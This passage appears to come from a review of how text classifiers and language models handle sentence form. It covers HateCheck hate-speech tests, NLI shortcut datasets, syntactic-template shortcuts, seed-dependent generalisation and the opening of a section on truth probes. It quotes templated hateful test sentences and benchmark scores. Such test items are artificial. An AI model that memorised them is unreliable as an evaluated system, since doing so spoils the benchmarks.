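In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 functional tests for detectors of English hate speech. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They began with 59 candidate abilities to test, taken from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They dropped abilities for which people disagree about the correct label, such as recognising hateful humour. Of the final tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless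 sentences that resemble hateful ones.

Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 sentences from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. The template "I hate GROUP", for example, produces one sentence for each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators then labelled each sentence. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all other sentences from the same templates, which left 3,728.

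Four of the tests concern sentence form directly:

- **Questions** (140 cases), such as "Why is it that all GROUP are repulsive?", are hateful.
- **Opinions** (133 cases), which begin with words like "I think that", are also hateful.
- **Negated positive statements** (140 cases), such as "GROUP lives do not matter", are hateful.
- **Negated hateful statements** (133 cases), such as "No GROUP deserves to die", are harmless.

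Only some of HateCheck's cases form minimal pairs, in which a harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love GROUP" does from "I hate GROUP". The suite does not match each question with a statement in the same words, so a difference in a classifier's performance on questions and statements may partly reflect vocabulary.

### Results from 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors around the start of 2021, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. The other two were the commercial products Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja, from Two Hat. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with three tests of plain statements at the top.

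| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of hatred | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Statement of a negative attribute | hateful | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Dehumanising statement | hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Question | hateful | 80.7 | 75.0 | 99.3 | 9.3 |
| Opinion | hateful | 85.7 | 75.9 | 98.5 | 2.3 |
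| Negated positive statement | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hateful statement | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

Questions were not among the harder tests. The two BERT models scored 9 and 10 points lower on questions than on average across the three tests of plain statements, while Perspective scored about 2 points higher. Even for the BERT models, many of the other 17 hateful tests were harder than the questions: 7 for the first model and 10 for the second. For example, their accuracy was only 44% and 38% when the letters of a hateful word were separated by spaces.

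The BERT models' losses on questions are also based on few independent examples. The 140 cases come from only 20 templates, each used with seven groups, so a model that fails one template for every group loses 5 points. A loss of 9 or 10 points is equivalent to failing two templates.

The group named in a sentence could affect accuracy more than the sentence's form. Across all the templates that name a group, the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified 35% of cases about women and 69% to 74% of cases about each of the other groups. A detector that missed every hateful sentence about one group but caught every hateful sentence about the others would score 85.7% on every form.

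Negation was far harder than question form. The two negation tests have opposite correct labels, so a detector that gives every sentence the same label averages 50% across them. The four detectors averaged 49%, 36%, 50% and 50%. SiftNinja labelled almost everything harmless, so its 96.2% on negated hateful statements does not show that it handled negation.

The good results on questions may not hold for every kind of question. "Why is it that all GROUP are repulsive?" presupposes the insult, while "Are GROUP repulsive?" leaves open whether it is true, at least on its surface, and people might disagree about its label.

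### Language models on the same tests

Prompted language models greatly improved on these scores. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three smaller open models. They prompted each model with many definitions of hate speech, so their scores below are averages over those prompts, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

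| Test | gpt-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of hatred | 99.3 | 97.7 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Statement of a negative attribute | 100 | 99.8 | 77.9 | 92.9 |
| Dehumanising statement | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| Question | 100 | 99.8 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Opinion | 100 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 97.1 |
| Negated positive statement | 100 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 83.2 |
| Negated hateful statement | 91.0 | 63.1 | 91.7 | 78.1 |

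Mistral is the only one of these models that scored low on questions (74.8%), but it did equally badly on plain statements of hatred. Its scores on the three kinds of plain statement differ by 22 points, although all three have the same form, so its low score on questions cannot be attributed to the question form.

Llama-3 still labelled more than a third of negated hateful statements as hateful. It did worse on sentences that quote hateful speech to condemn it, such as "Statements like 'GROUP are scum' are deeply hurtful", misclassifying 94% of them. gpt-3.5-turbo misclassified 59%. With both negation and quotation, the models often classified sentences based on the hateful words without accounting for the effect of the surrounding words.

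Das and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo on versions of HateCheck in ten other languages. The model scored 94% on questions in Arabic and at least 99% in the other nine languages. On negated hateful statements, it scored 34% in Hindi and 41% in Arabic, compared with 84% to 100% in the other eight. Negation probably explains only part of the low score in Hindi, because the model was also right on only 51% of neutral Hindi sentences that mention a protected group.

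The best models of 2026 make few errors on HateCheck overall. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, measured macro-F1 scores of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.960 for Jev, the typed decision model described earlier. The instructions gave the models some help with sentence form by stating that a question, an opinion or a negation can still be abusive, and by telling them to judge negated hate by its meaning.

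Even with these scores, a model could do poorly on one of the tests. A macro-F1 of 0.976 corresponds to about 77 errors in 3,728 cases. If those errors were spread evenly, accuracy would be about 98% on every test, but if they all fell on negated hateful statements, accuracy on that test would be only 42%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but the overall score is not enough to conclude that GPT-6 Sol handles negation well.

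Fine-tuned classifiers can still do very badly. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.273 after training on one collection of social media posts and 0.334 after training on another. Labelling every case harmless would score 0.238. A third DistilBERT model scored 0.845 after training on sentences that people had written to fool detectors, including near-identical pairs with opposite labels.

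*SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of the suite for Southeast Asian languages, also finds that harmless sentences with offensive words remain difficult. In one of its test sets, nine fine-tuned language models were right on at least 91% of cases in each test of plain hateful statements, but on only 25% to 63% of harmless sentences with profanity. The scores on the harmless sentences are all close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests that this test had very few cases.

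Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that a particular weakness did not appear. gpt-3.5-turbo was right on all 140 questions, but these came from only 20 templates. Even if the templates were a random sample of hateful questions, 20 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). A model may also have seen the test during training. Melis and colleagues suspect this of Llama-3, which did best on HateCheck when they gave it no definition of hate speech.

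### More natural test sentences

HateCheck's sentences average only nine words, and their structure is simple. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, wrote a more varied version with the help of a language model. They covered 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out those on spelling, and built the new cases in two steps:

1. They gave GPT-3.5 a description of each test and asked it to write messages that fit, which produced 5,874 candidates.
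2. They used an NLI classifier to check whether each message had the right label and form, and kept 4,731.

For negated hateful statements, the classifier first had to find a negation in the message. The program then deleted the negating words, and the classifier had to find hate speech in what remained. This check removed messages such as "GROUP deserve to be celebrated", which is harmless but contains no negation. Negated hateful statements were among the five kinds of case that GPT-3.5 most often got wrong.

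To measure how natural the sentences were, Jin and colleagues calculated their perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. HateCheck's sentences averaged 67.5 and the new ones averaged 21.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in naturalness, because text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another. However, the new sentences also shared fewer word sequences with one another.

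Jin and colleagues then tested HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, on both suites. On hateful questions and negated positive statements, its accuracy was up to 30 points lower on the new sentences than on HateCheck's. A detector can therefore score well on a form in templates but do much worse on the same form in more natural text.

HateBERT also did worse on the new plain statements, so form alone does not explain this gap. GPT-3.5 often expressed hate indirectly, without slurs or profanity, as in "Do GROUP not see that their relationships are unnatural?", so the new questions differ from the old ones in content as well as style. Their labels are also less certain. Human annotators agreed with the intended label for over 90% of a sample of 951 unfiltered and filtered messages, compared with 99.4% agreement on HateCheck's original cases by a stricter standard.

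### Word overlap and word order

In NLI, a rewrite can reverse the relation between two sentences while leaving almost all their words in place. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used such pairs in HANS, a test set they introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that NLI classifiers use three shortcuts, or heuristics, each of which predicts entailment when the two sentences match in a certain way:

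- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. An example is "The doctor and the nurse called the patient" with "The doctor called the nurse".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. An example is "The patient near the nurses slept" with "The nurses slept".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. An example is "If the nurse slept, the patient left" with "The nurse slept".

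The premise does not entail the hypothesis in any of these examples, so all three heuristics give the wrong answer. HANS also contains pairs for which they give the right answer. A classifier that always follows them would score 100% on entailed pairs, 0% on non-entailed pairs and 50% overall, so researchers need to report accuracy on the two halves separately.

Passive sentences show why word overlap is misleading. "The nurse was called by the patient" entails "The patient called the nurse", because the roles stay the same. It does not entail "The nurse called the patient", although that hypothesis keeps the nouns in their original order. A classifier needs grammar to tell the two hypotheses apart, since they contain the same words.

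McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MultiNLI. All four did well on MultiNLI test data but mostly predicted entailment on HANS. On HANS pairs without entailment, they scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. Retraining the same model can change its HANS score considerably, as the next section describes.

Later fine-tuned models rely less on word overlap for some sentence forms, but not for all. *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on sentence pairs with almost complete overlap. Both did well when the premise was a negated statement or a conditional. But after a premise like "The doctor might shed tears again", they usually labelled "The doctor shed tears again" as entailed, although "might" does not establish that it happened.

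### Questions as premises

A question does not assert its content, but it can still convey information. "Did the clinic treat the child again?" leaves open whether the clinic treated the child this time, but "again" indicates that it had treated the child before. Information that a speaker takes for granted in this way is called a presupposition, and a word that introduces one is called a trigger.

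The table shows how two hypotheses relate to five forms of the statement "The clinic treated the child again". The first hypothesis is the statement's presupposition, "The clinic had treated the child before". The second is the original statement.

| Form of the premise | Premise | Presupposition | Original content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The clinic treated the child again. | entailment | entailment |
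| Negation | The clinic did not treat the child again. | entailment | contradiction |
| Question | Did the clinic treat the child again? | entailment | neutral |
| Conditional | If the clinic had treated the child again, … | entailment | contradiction |
| Modal | The clinic might treat the child again. | entailment | neutral |

The same change of form can preserve the label for one hypothesis and change it for another. Turning the statement into a question leaves the presupposition entailed but makes the original content neutral. The conditional contradicts the original content because "had treated" implies that the treatment did not happen.

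Jeretic, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested such pairs with IMPPRES, a template-based dataset with nine kinds of trigger. They concluded that models such as BERT had learned that some presuppositions survive in all these forms, including those triggered by "only" and possessives. They did not check whether people agreed with the expected labels.

Asami and Sugawara collected about nine human judgements for each of 900 IMPPRES pairs. For three kinds of trigger, people gave the expected label only 66% to 74% of the time even when the premise was a plain statement. A model that scored lower on those triggers would not necessarily be making errors.

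People and DeBERTa differed clearly on questions with one of the more reliable triggers. For example, "Did all nine actors that left sleep?" presupposes that exactly nine actors left. People accepted presuppositions of this kind in 83% of cases, while DeBERTa accepted them in only 50%.

Asami and Sugawara then built PROPRES, a set of 12,000 pairs with six new kinds of trigger. The rate at which people accepted the presupposition ranged from about 55% to almost 100%, depending on the trigger and form. It was 67% for questions with an adverb of manner, such as "Did the man hurt others seriously?" Listeners tend to assume that the man hurt others if the speaker stresses "seriously", but are less likely to if the speaker stresses "man". Written text usually doesn't show stress, so there may be no single correct label.

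### Conflicting results on questions

Both datasets include controls, which use the original content as the hypothesis. They help detect when a classifier gets a presupposition right for the wrong reason. For example, after "Did the doctor shed tears again?", the hypothesis "The doctor had not shed tears before" contradicts the presupposition. A classifier that predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not" would label this pair correctly. But it would mislabel the control "The doctor did not shed tears again", whose expected label is neutral.

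The two studies report different results on how well models handle these controls. Jeretic and colleagues found that BERT correctly labelled most question controls neutral. On the PROPRES controls, RoBERTa scored only 32% and DeBERTa 50%. DeBERTa's performance on questions depended almost entirely on whether the hypothesis contained "not". It correctly predicted neutral for 97% of affirmative hypotheses but wrongly predicted contradiction for 97% of negated ones.

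Asami and Sugawara attribute the disagreement to their new triggers, which they think make the test more thorough. But the studies also used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the triggers. Running BERT on PROPRES, or comparing all three models on the controls of both datasets, would help separate these explanations.

The expected labels are another problem. The PROPRES question controls are labelled neutral on the theory that questions have no truth value, but people labelled only 51% of them neutral. For affirmative hypotheses, 47% of their answers were entailment, perhaps because they took the question as a request to confirm something the speaker already believed. Asami and Sugawara also suspect that their instructions confused people, since it is hard to imagine a situation in which a question is true.

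Asami and Sugawara excluded DeBERTa's PROPRES results for presuppositions in questions because the model failed the controls. Their clearest evidence of how DeBERTa handles presuppositions comes from other sentence forms. For example, in negated sentences with an adverb of manner, it accepted the presupposition in 8.5% of cases, compared with 58% for people.

Natural text is less artificial than templates but allows less control over wording. *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) studies speaker commitment, or how strongly a speaker appears to believe something. Someone who asks "Do you know that the clinic is closed?" usually believes it is, while someone who asks "Do you think that the clinic is closed?" may not. The two questions have the same form, so a classifier has to consider the verb's meaning as well as the form.

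The CommitmentBank is a collection of natural passages, each containing a verb such as "know" or "think" in a question, a negated sentence, a conditional or a sentence with a modal such as "might". People rated how committed the speaker was to the truth of the content that follows the verb. Two systems of the time, tested on this collection, did fairly well on some groups of examples, including negated sentences, but poorly on others, including conditionals. Good results on one form therefore did not carry over to the rest, even though none of the four asserts the content that follows the verb.

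## Experiments that control the sentence forms in the training data

Rewriting a test sentence can show that a classifier's prediction depends on form, but not where that dependence came from. A toxicity detector that misses hateful questions may have learned from its training data that questions are usually harmless. Or it may have been trained on too few questions of any kind, or the weakness may come from pretraining. Experimenters can separate these explanations by controlling which forms appear with which content in the training data.

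Suppose a researcher trains a topic classifier on health texts that are all questions and sports texts that are all statements. If it labels "Does the team play on Sunday?" as health, the question form is the likely reason. To confirm this, the researcher trains a second classifier on health statements and sports questions. If the second classifier labels that question as sports but labels "The team plays on Sunday" as health, the error has switched from the question to the statement, so the pairing of form and topic in the training data caused it.

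### One template for each subject area

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies what a language model learns when each subject area in its training data has its own syntactic template. A template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, participle for "Where is Paris located?" The researchers call a template t spuriously predictive of an area d when P(t|d) is much larger than P(t), meaning the template is far more common in that area than in the data as a whole.

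They tested for this with five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Same template? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | yes | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | none |
| Disfluent (random words) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | none |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | France |

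The original answer remains correct for the synonym and paraphrase versions, but not for the antonym and disfluent versions. A model that answers "France" to all five is responding to something other than the question's meaning, which could be the template or the word "Paris" alone. Shaib and colleagues therefore also combined the facts of one area with the template of another. If the model has only memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the template should not affect its answer.

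Shaib and colleagues built their training data from pairs such as Paris and France, taken from a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The pairs covered 17 kinds of fact, such as country, occupation and genre, and each kind had one template. The template for countries was "{subject} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {object}". All the templates were statements, and all were about this vague, so that the words would not give away the subject area. The researchers used the resulting 21,606 examples to fine-tune OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and then tested whether the models completed each sentence with the right object.

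The table gives the proportion of correct completions for the instruct models, which had already been trained further to follow instructions. "Own" means the template paired with the fact's area in training, and "other" means a different area's template.

| Version | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
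| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With another area's template, the 13B model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 on exact wording and from 0.84 to 0.50 on paraphrases. The three base models, which did not have the instruction training, showed similar drops. Across all six models, the drop on exact wording averaged 0.51.

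The table separates two effects. A paraphrase of the model's own template has an unfamiliar structure, while another area's template has a familiar structure with the wrong association. The unfamiliar structure lowered accuracy by 0.40 for the 1B model but only 0.10 for the 13B model. The wrong association lowered it by 0.51 and 0.54 respectively, so the larger model was no more robust to it.

Each template in this experiment occurred in every sentence of its own area and in no other area, which is the strongest possible pairing. P(t|d) was therefore 1, while P(t) would be about 0.06 if the 17 areas were equally large. Natural training data rarely contain such a complete pairing, so the size of the drops is not an estimate of the drops in ordinary use.

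### What the models learned from the templates

Random words in the same sequence of parts of speech did not work as well as the original words, so the models did not rely on that sequence alone. The 13B model scored only 0.13 on disfluent prompts with its own template. Shaib and colleagues report a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the disfluent scores suggest that such answers were uncommon in the controlled experiment.

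The models may have relied partly on small grammatical words. The synonym version of the country template begins "is broadly accepted to have a", and the antonym version begins "is specifically perceived to lack a". Both keep "is", "to" and "a" in their original places. The disfluent version, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only "to". A test that replaced only the grammatical words would help separate their effect from that of the template.

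The high antonym scores, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning, are also weaker evidence than they seem. The full antonym version reads that the subject is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" the object, and lacking a detachment is close to having an association.

Some of the wrong answers make sense given the training data. When the researchers put Catalonia into a template that the training data paired with the question of what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". The sentence said only that Catalonia was associated with something, so the template was the best available clue to the kind of answer wanted. The model had learned the pairing, as the researchers intended, but the result does not establish that it would ignore words that state the relation clearly. Testing that would require sentences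 such as "What food do they eat in Paris?" in a template that the model associates with geography.

### Checking models that are already trained

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in models whose training they had not controlled. They used FlanV2, a training collection that phrases each of its tasks with a fixed set of templates. Two of the tasks they chose are text classification. Sentiment140 asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI is an NLI task. The check had three steps:

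1. Put each text into every available template and record which combinations the model answers correctly.
2. Treat the correct combinations as in-domain and the others as cross-domain.
3. Replace each template with its synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions, and compare accuracy between the two groups.

In the results below, the in-domain score stands before each arrow and the cross-domain score after it.

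| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| OLMo-2-7B, E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
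| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

OLMo's accuracy on Sentiment140 fell by 0.37 for synonyms and 0.35 for paraphrases, and it fell less on E-SNLI. Shaib and colleagues conclude that OLMo and GPT-4o depend on associations between template and task. They attribute Llama's steady scores on E-SNLI to memorised answers. Llama could also have inferred the task from the pair of sentences, regardless of the surrounding words.

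The main difficulty is the second step, which sorts the combinations by the model's own answers. Here "cross-domain" means a combination that the model got wrong, whereas in the controlled experiment it meant a pairing that was absent from training. A model can get a tweet wrong simply because the tweet is hard. Suppose that no template is associated with the task, and that half the tweets are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer under any wording, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Accuracy on the synonym version would still be 75% for combinations that the model first got right and 37.5% for those it got wrong. That gap is as large as OLMo's. The researchers exclude texts that a model gets right with every template, which removes some easy texts but leaves the hard ones.

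The groups also seem to have been tiny. Llama's scores on Sentiment140 are all close to multiples of 1/6 in-domain and 1/9 cross-domain, and GPT-4o's are close to multiples of 1/16 and 1/14. If these denominators are the numbers of cases, GPT-4o's score on synonyms fell from 11 correct out of 16 (0.69) to 5 out of 14 (0.36).

The antonym scores have a separate problem. One prompt asks "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a positive tweet, but the expected answer is still "positive". A model that correctly replies "neutral" gets no credit.

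Of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on both tasks. The check shows that its accuracy on them varies with phrasing, but not that the pairing of templates with tasks is the cause. For GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, even training on the tasks is an assumption, and Shaib and colleagues call those results speculative. They also tested no reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. With public training data, researchers could sort the templates by the tasks they accompanied in training instead of by the model's answers. Retraining the model with a different pairing would give even stronger evidence, but would take much more compute.

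### Turning statements into questions

Other experiments train language models to turn statements into yes/no questions. The models generate text rather than classify it, so their error rates don't directly measure how often a classifier fails on questions. But the experiments control the training sentences closely enough to show which of two rules a model has learned.

English forms a yes/no question by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. A simpler but incorrect rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. For many sentences the two rules agree. Both turn "The clinic will treat the children who can walk" into "Will the clinic treat the children who can walk?" They disagree when another clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The clinic that can treat children will open":

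- The correct rule, which researchers call hierarchical because it follows the structure of the clauses, gives "Will the clinic that can treat children open?"
- The incorrect rule, which they call linear because it follows the order of the words, gives "Can the clinic that treat children will open?"

The experimenters limit the question-forming part of the training data to sentences on which the hierarchical and linear rules agree. A model can reach 100% on in-distribution test sentences with either rule. On sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it uses the hierarchical rule and 0% if it uses the linear rule.

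Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that other sentences in the training data can determine which rule a model learns. They trained small language models from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. The models had to form questions and, in some examples, repeat a statement unchanged. The researchers varied only the repeated statements and trained 50 models on each version of the data. These 50 models differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

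When the training data had no statements to repeat, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. The result was the same when every repeated statement had its extra clause at the end, as in "The clinic will treat the children who can walk". When the extra clause always came between the subject and the verb, a structure called centre embedding, most models learned the hierarchical rule, even though the training data never included a centre-embedded statement turned into a question. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the distance between related words. If the verb directly follows its subject, a model can predict it from the neighbouring words. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to track two subjects and their verbs across a varying distance, which is easier if it represents the clause structure.

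The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than about five distinct structures among the centre-embedded statements, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures seen in training but not to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably learned it as a general rule. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the disambiguating sentences often rose and fell throughout training, so the result depended on when training stopped. However, when 99% of the repeated statements had the extra clause at the end, greater variety in the other 1% made the models settle on the incorrect linear rule.

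The same researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, changing verbs from the past to the present tense. The model has to make the verb agree with its subject rather than with the nearest noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet are here". When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on sentences like this one. As the share rose to 50%, most learned the correct rule.

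Natural text can be just as ambiguous between the rules. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained two types of neural network on sentences that adults had spoken to children. On ordinary questions, the models chose the right first word almost every time. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, the models followed the linear rule more often. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, a model usually began the question with the same one, wherever it stood in the statement. The researchers note that models trained on large amounts of internet text have done well on yes/no questions in other studies, so larger and more varied training data may supply the missing evidence.

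### Equal accuracy, different rules

In many of these experiments, models that behave the same on in-distribution data behave in opposite ways on new forms. Qin and colleagues trained models on mixtures of the two kinds of repeated statement. The runs whose accuracy stabilized ended at either 100% or 0% on the disambiguating sentences, even with the same training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared 79 question-forming models that differed essentially only in random seed. All 79 had perfect in-distribution accuracy, but they fell into a linear group and a hierarchical group.

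Fine-tuned classifiers had shown similar variation earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI and tested every version on HANS. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MultiNLI, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

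*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these 100 classifiers. On pairs with complete word overlap, one group used syntax and did relatively well, while the other largely ignored word order and failed. The paper also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings with low training loss. Training can therefore end in either basin with no sign of a problem in the training results.

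The split also appears outside toy tasks, although the evidence from larger models concerns answer format more than grammar. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) made 80 copies of the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer. They trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was questions, one group of copies scored near 0% because they did not produce a valid answer, and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 copies scored around 25% or above. Copies of a model three times as large did so even with 10% questions.

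Because of this variation, a test of one model may not show how models from other training runs would perform. Suppose that 70% of training runs learn a rule that works on a new form and 30% learn one that fails completely. The average accuracy on that form is 70%, but no individual model has an accuracy near 70%. A researcher who trains one model has a 70% chance of missing the problem. With three models the chance is 34% (0.7³), and with ten it is about 3%. Many of the BERT scores in earlier comparisons of sentence forms may come from a single run, and another run could have given a quite different result.

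### What carries over to classifiers

The question-formation results carry over to classifiers in one respect. Perfect in-distribution accuracy may be compatible with several rules, and the training data and chance together determine which one a model learns. The results do not imply that a classifier will confuse questions with statements, because a classifier does not have to move auxiliaries. The models were also small, and most had no pretraining on natural text.

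Li and colleagues demonstrated this directly with 270 small classifiers. The classifiers labelled strings of brackets as valid or invalid, and the training data fitted two rules. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

- **Equal count:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

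Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". The equal-count rule also accepts "())(", but the other rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained no strings that only the equal-count rule accepts.

All 270 classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings. On strings that distinguish the rules, some followed the equal-count rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. A third group judged these strings by their first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on in-distribution strings, where it would have failed. Errors on a new form can therefore come from a shortcut that in-distribution tests do not detect. With the architecture and training settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples could shift accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

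Like the repeated statements in Qin and colleagues' experiment, training sentences that are not questions might affect how a sentiment classifier behaves on questions. Counting the questions in its training set would then not be enough to predict that behaviour. One obvious response is to add more varied forms to the training data. None of these studies varied how clause types were paired with labels in a natural-language classification task. Shaib and colleagues' training sentences were all statements, and the question-formation models produced questions instead of labelling them. How much a classifier's errors on questions follow from the labels that questions had in training remains to be measured with such an experiment.

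### Reading question type from a model's activations

A classifier can use clause type as a shortcut only if its internal representation contains information about clause type. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) tested a closely related distinction, between yes/no questions and questions with a word such as "who" or "where". They trained probes on the activations of Glot500-m, a language model covering 511 languages. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the frequencies of words and word fragments, without word order. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best layer of the model and the better of two frequency-based classifiers.

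| Language | Frequencies | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 |

The English probe was right on 97.3% of questions. Kokot and Poelman also trained probes on shuffled labels, to check that a probe could not fit just any labels. Judging by their figures, the English probe appears to have scored about 50% on these, which is chance. In Arabic, the frequencies worked better than the probe, probably because a separate particle marks yes/no questions. The study did not test whether a probe can tell questions from statements. In written English this is probably easier, since a question mark is usually enough.

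A classifier built on such a model therefore has access to this information but may not use it. In 59 of Li and colleagues' 79 question-forming models, at least one attention head, a component that selects which earlier words to draw on, concentrated on the main auxiliary. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule. But when the researchers overwrote these heads' attention patterns, accuracy on the disambiguating sentences changed by less than one percentage point on average. In some of the bracket classifiers, removing the patterns that tracked nesting even made the model follow the nesting rule more closely.

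## Truth classifiers built on a language model's internal activations

A truth probe distinguishes true statements from false ones. Developers usually train it on short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", which are easy to label, but they want to use it on a language model's answers to questions, often in the middle of a conversation. A truth probe therefore nearly always has to work on text that differs in form from its training data. This difference matters more for truth than for most labels, because negating a statement reverses its truth value and turning it into a question leaves it without one.

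### Training a truth probe

Training takes three steps:

1. Collect true and false statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used six sets, covering topics such as cities, inventors, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations. Each affirmative statement also had a negated version with the opposite label.
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one layer for the last token, which is usually the full stop. (A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) Each token's activations can draw only on the text up to that point, so only those at the last token can reflect the whole statement.
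3. Fit a classifier to the recorded activations and their labels.

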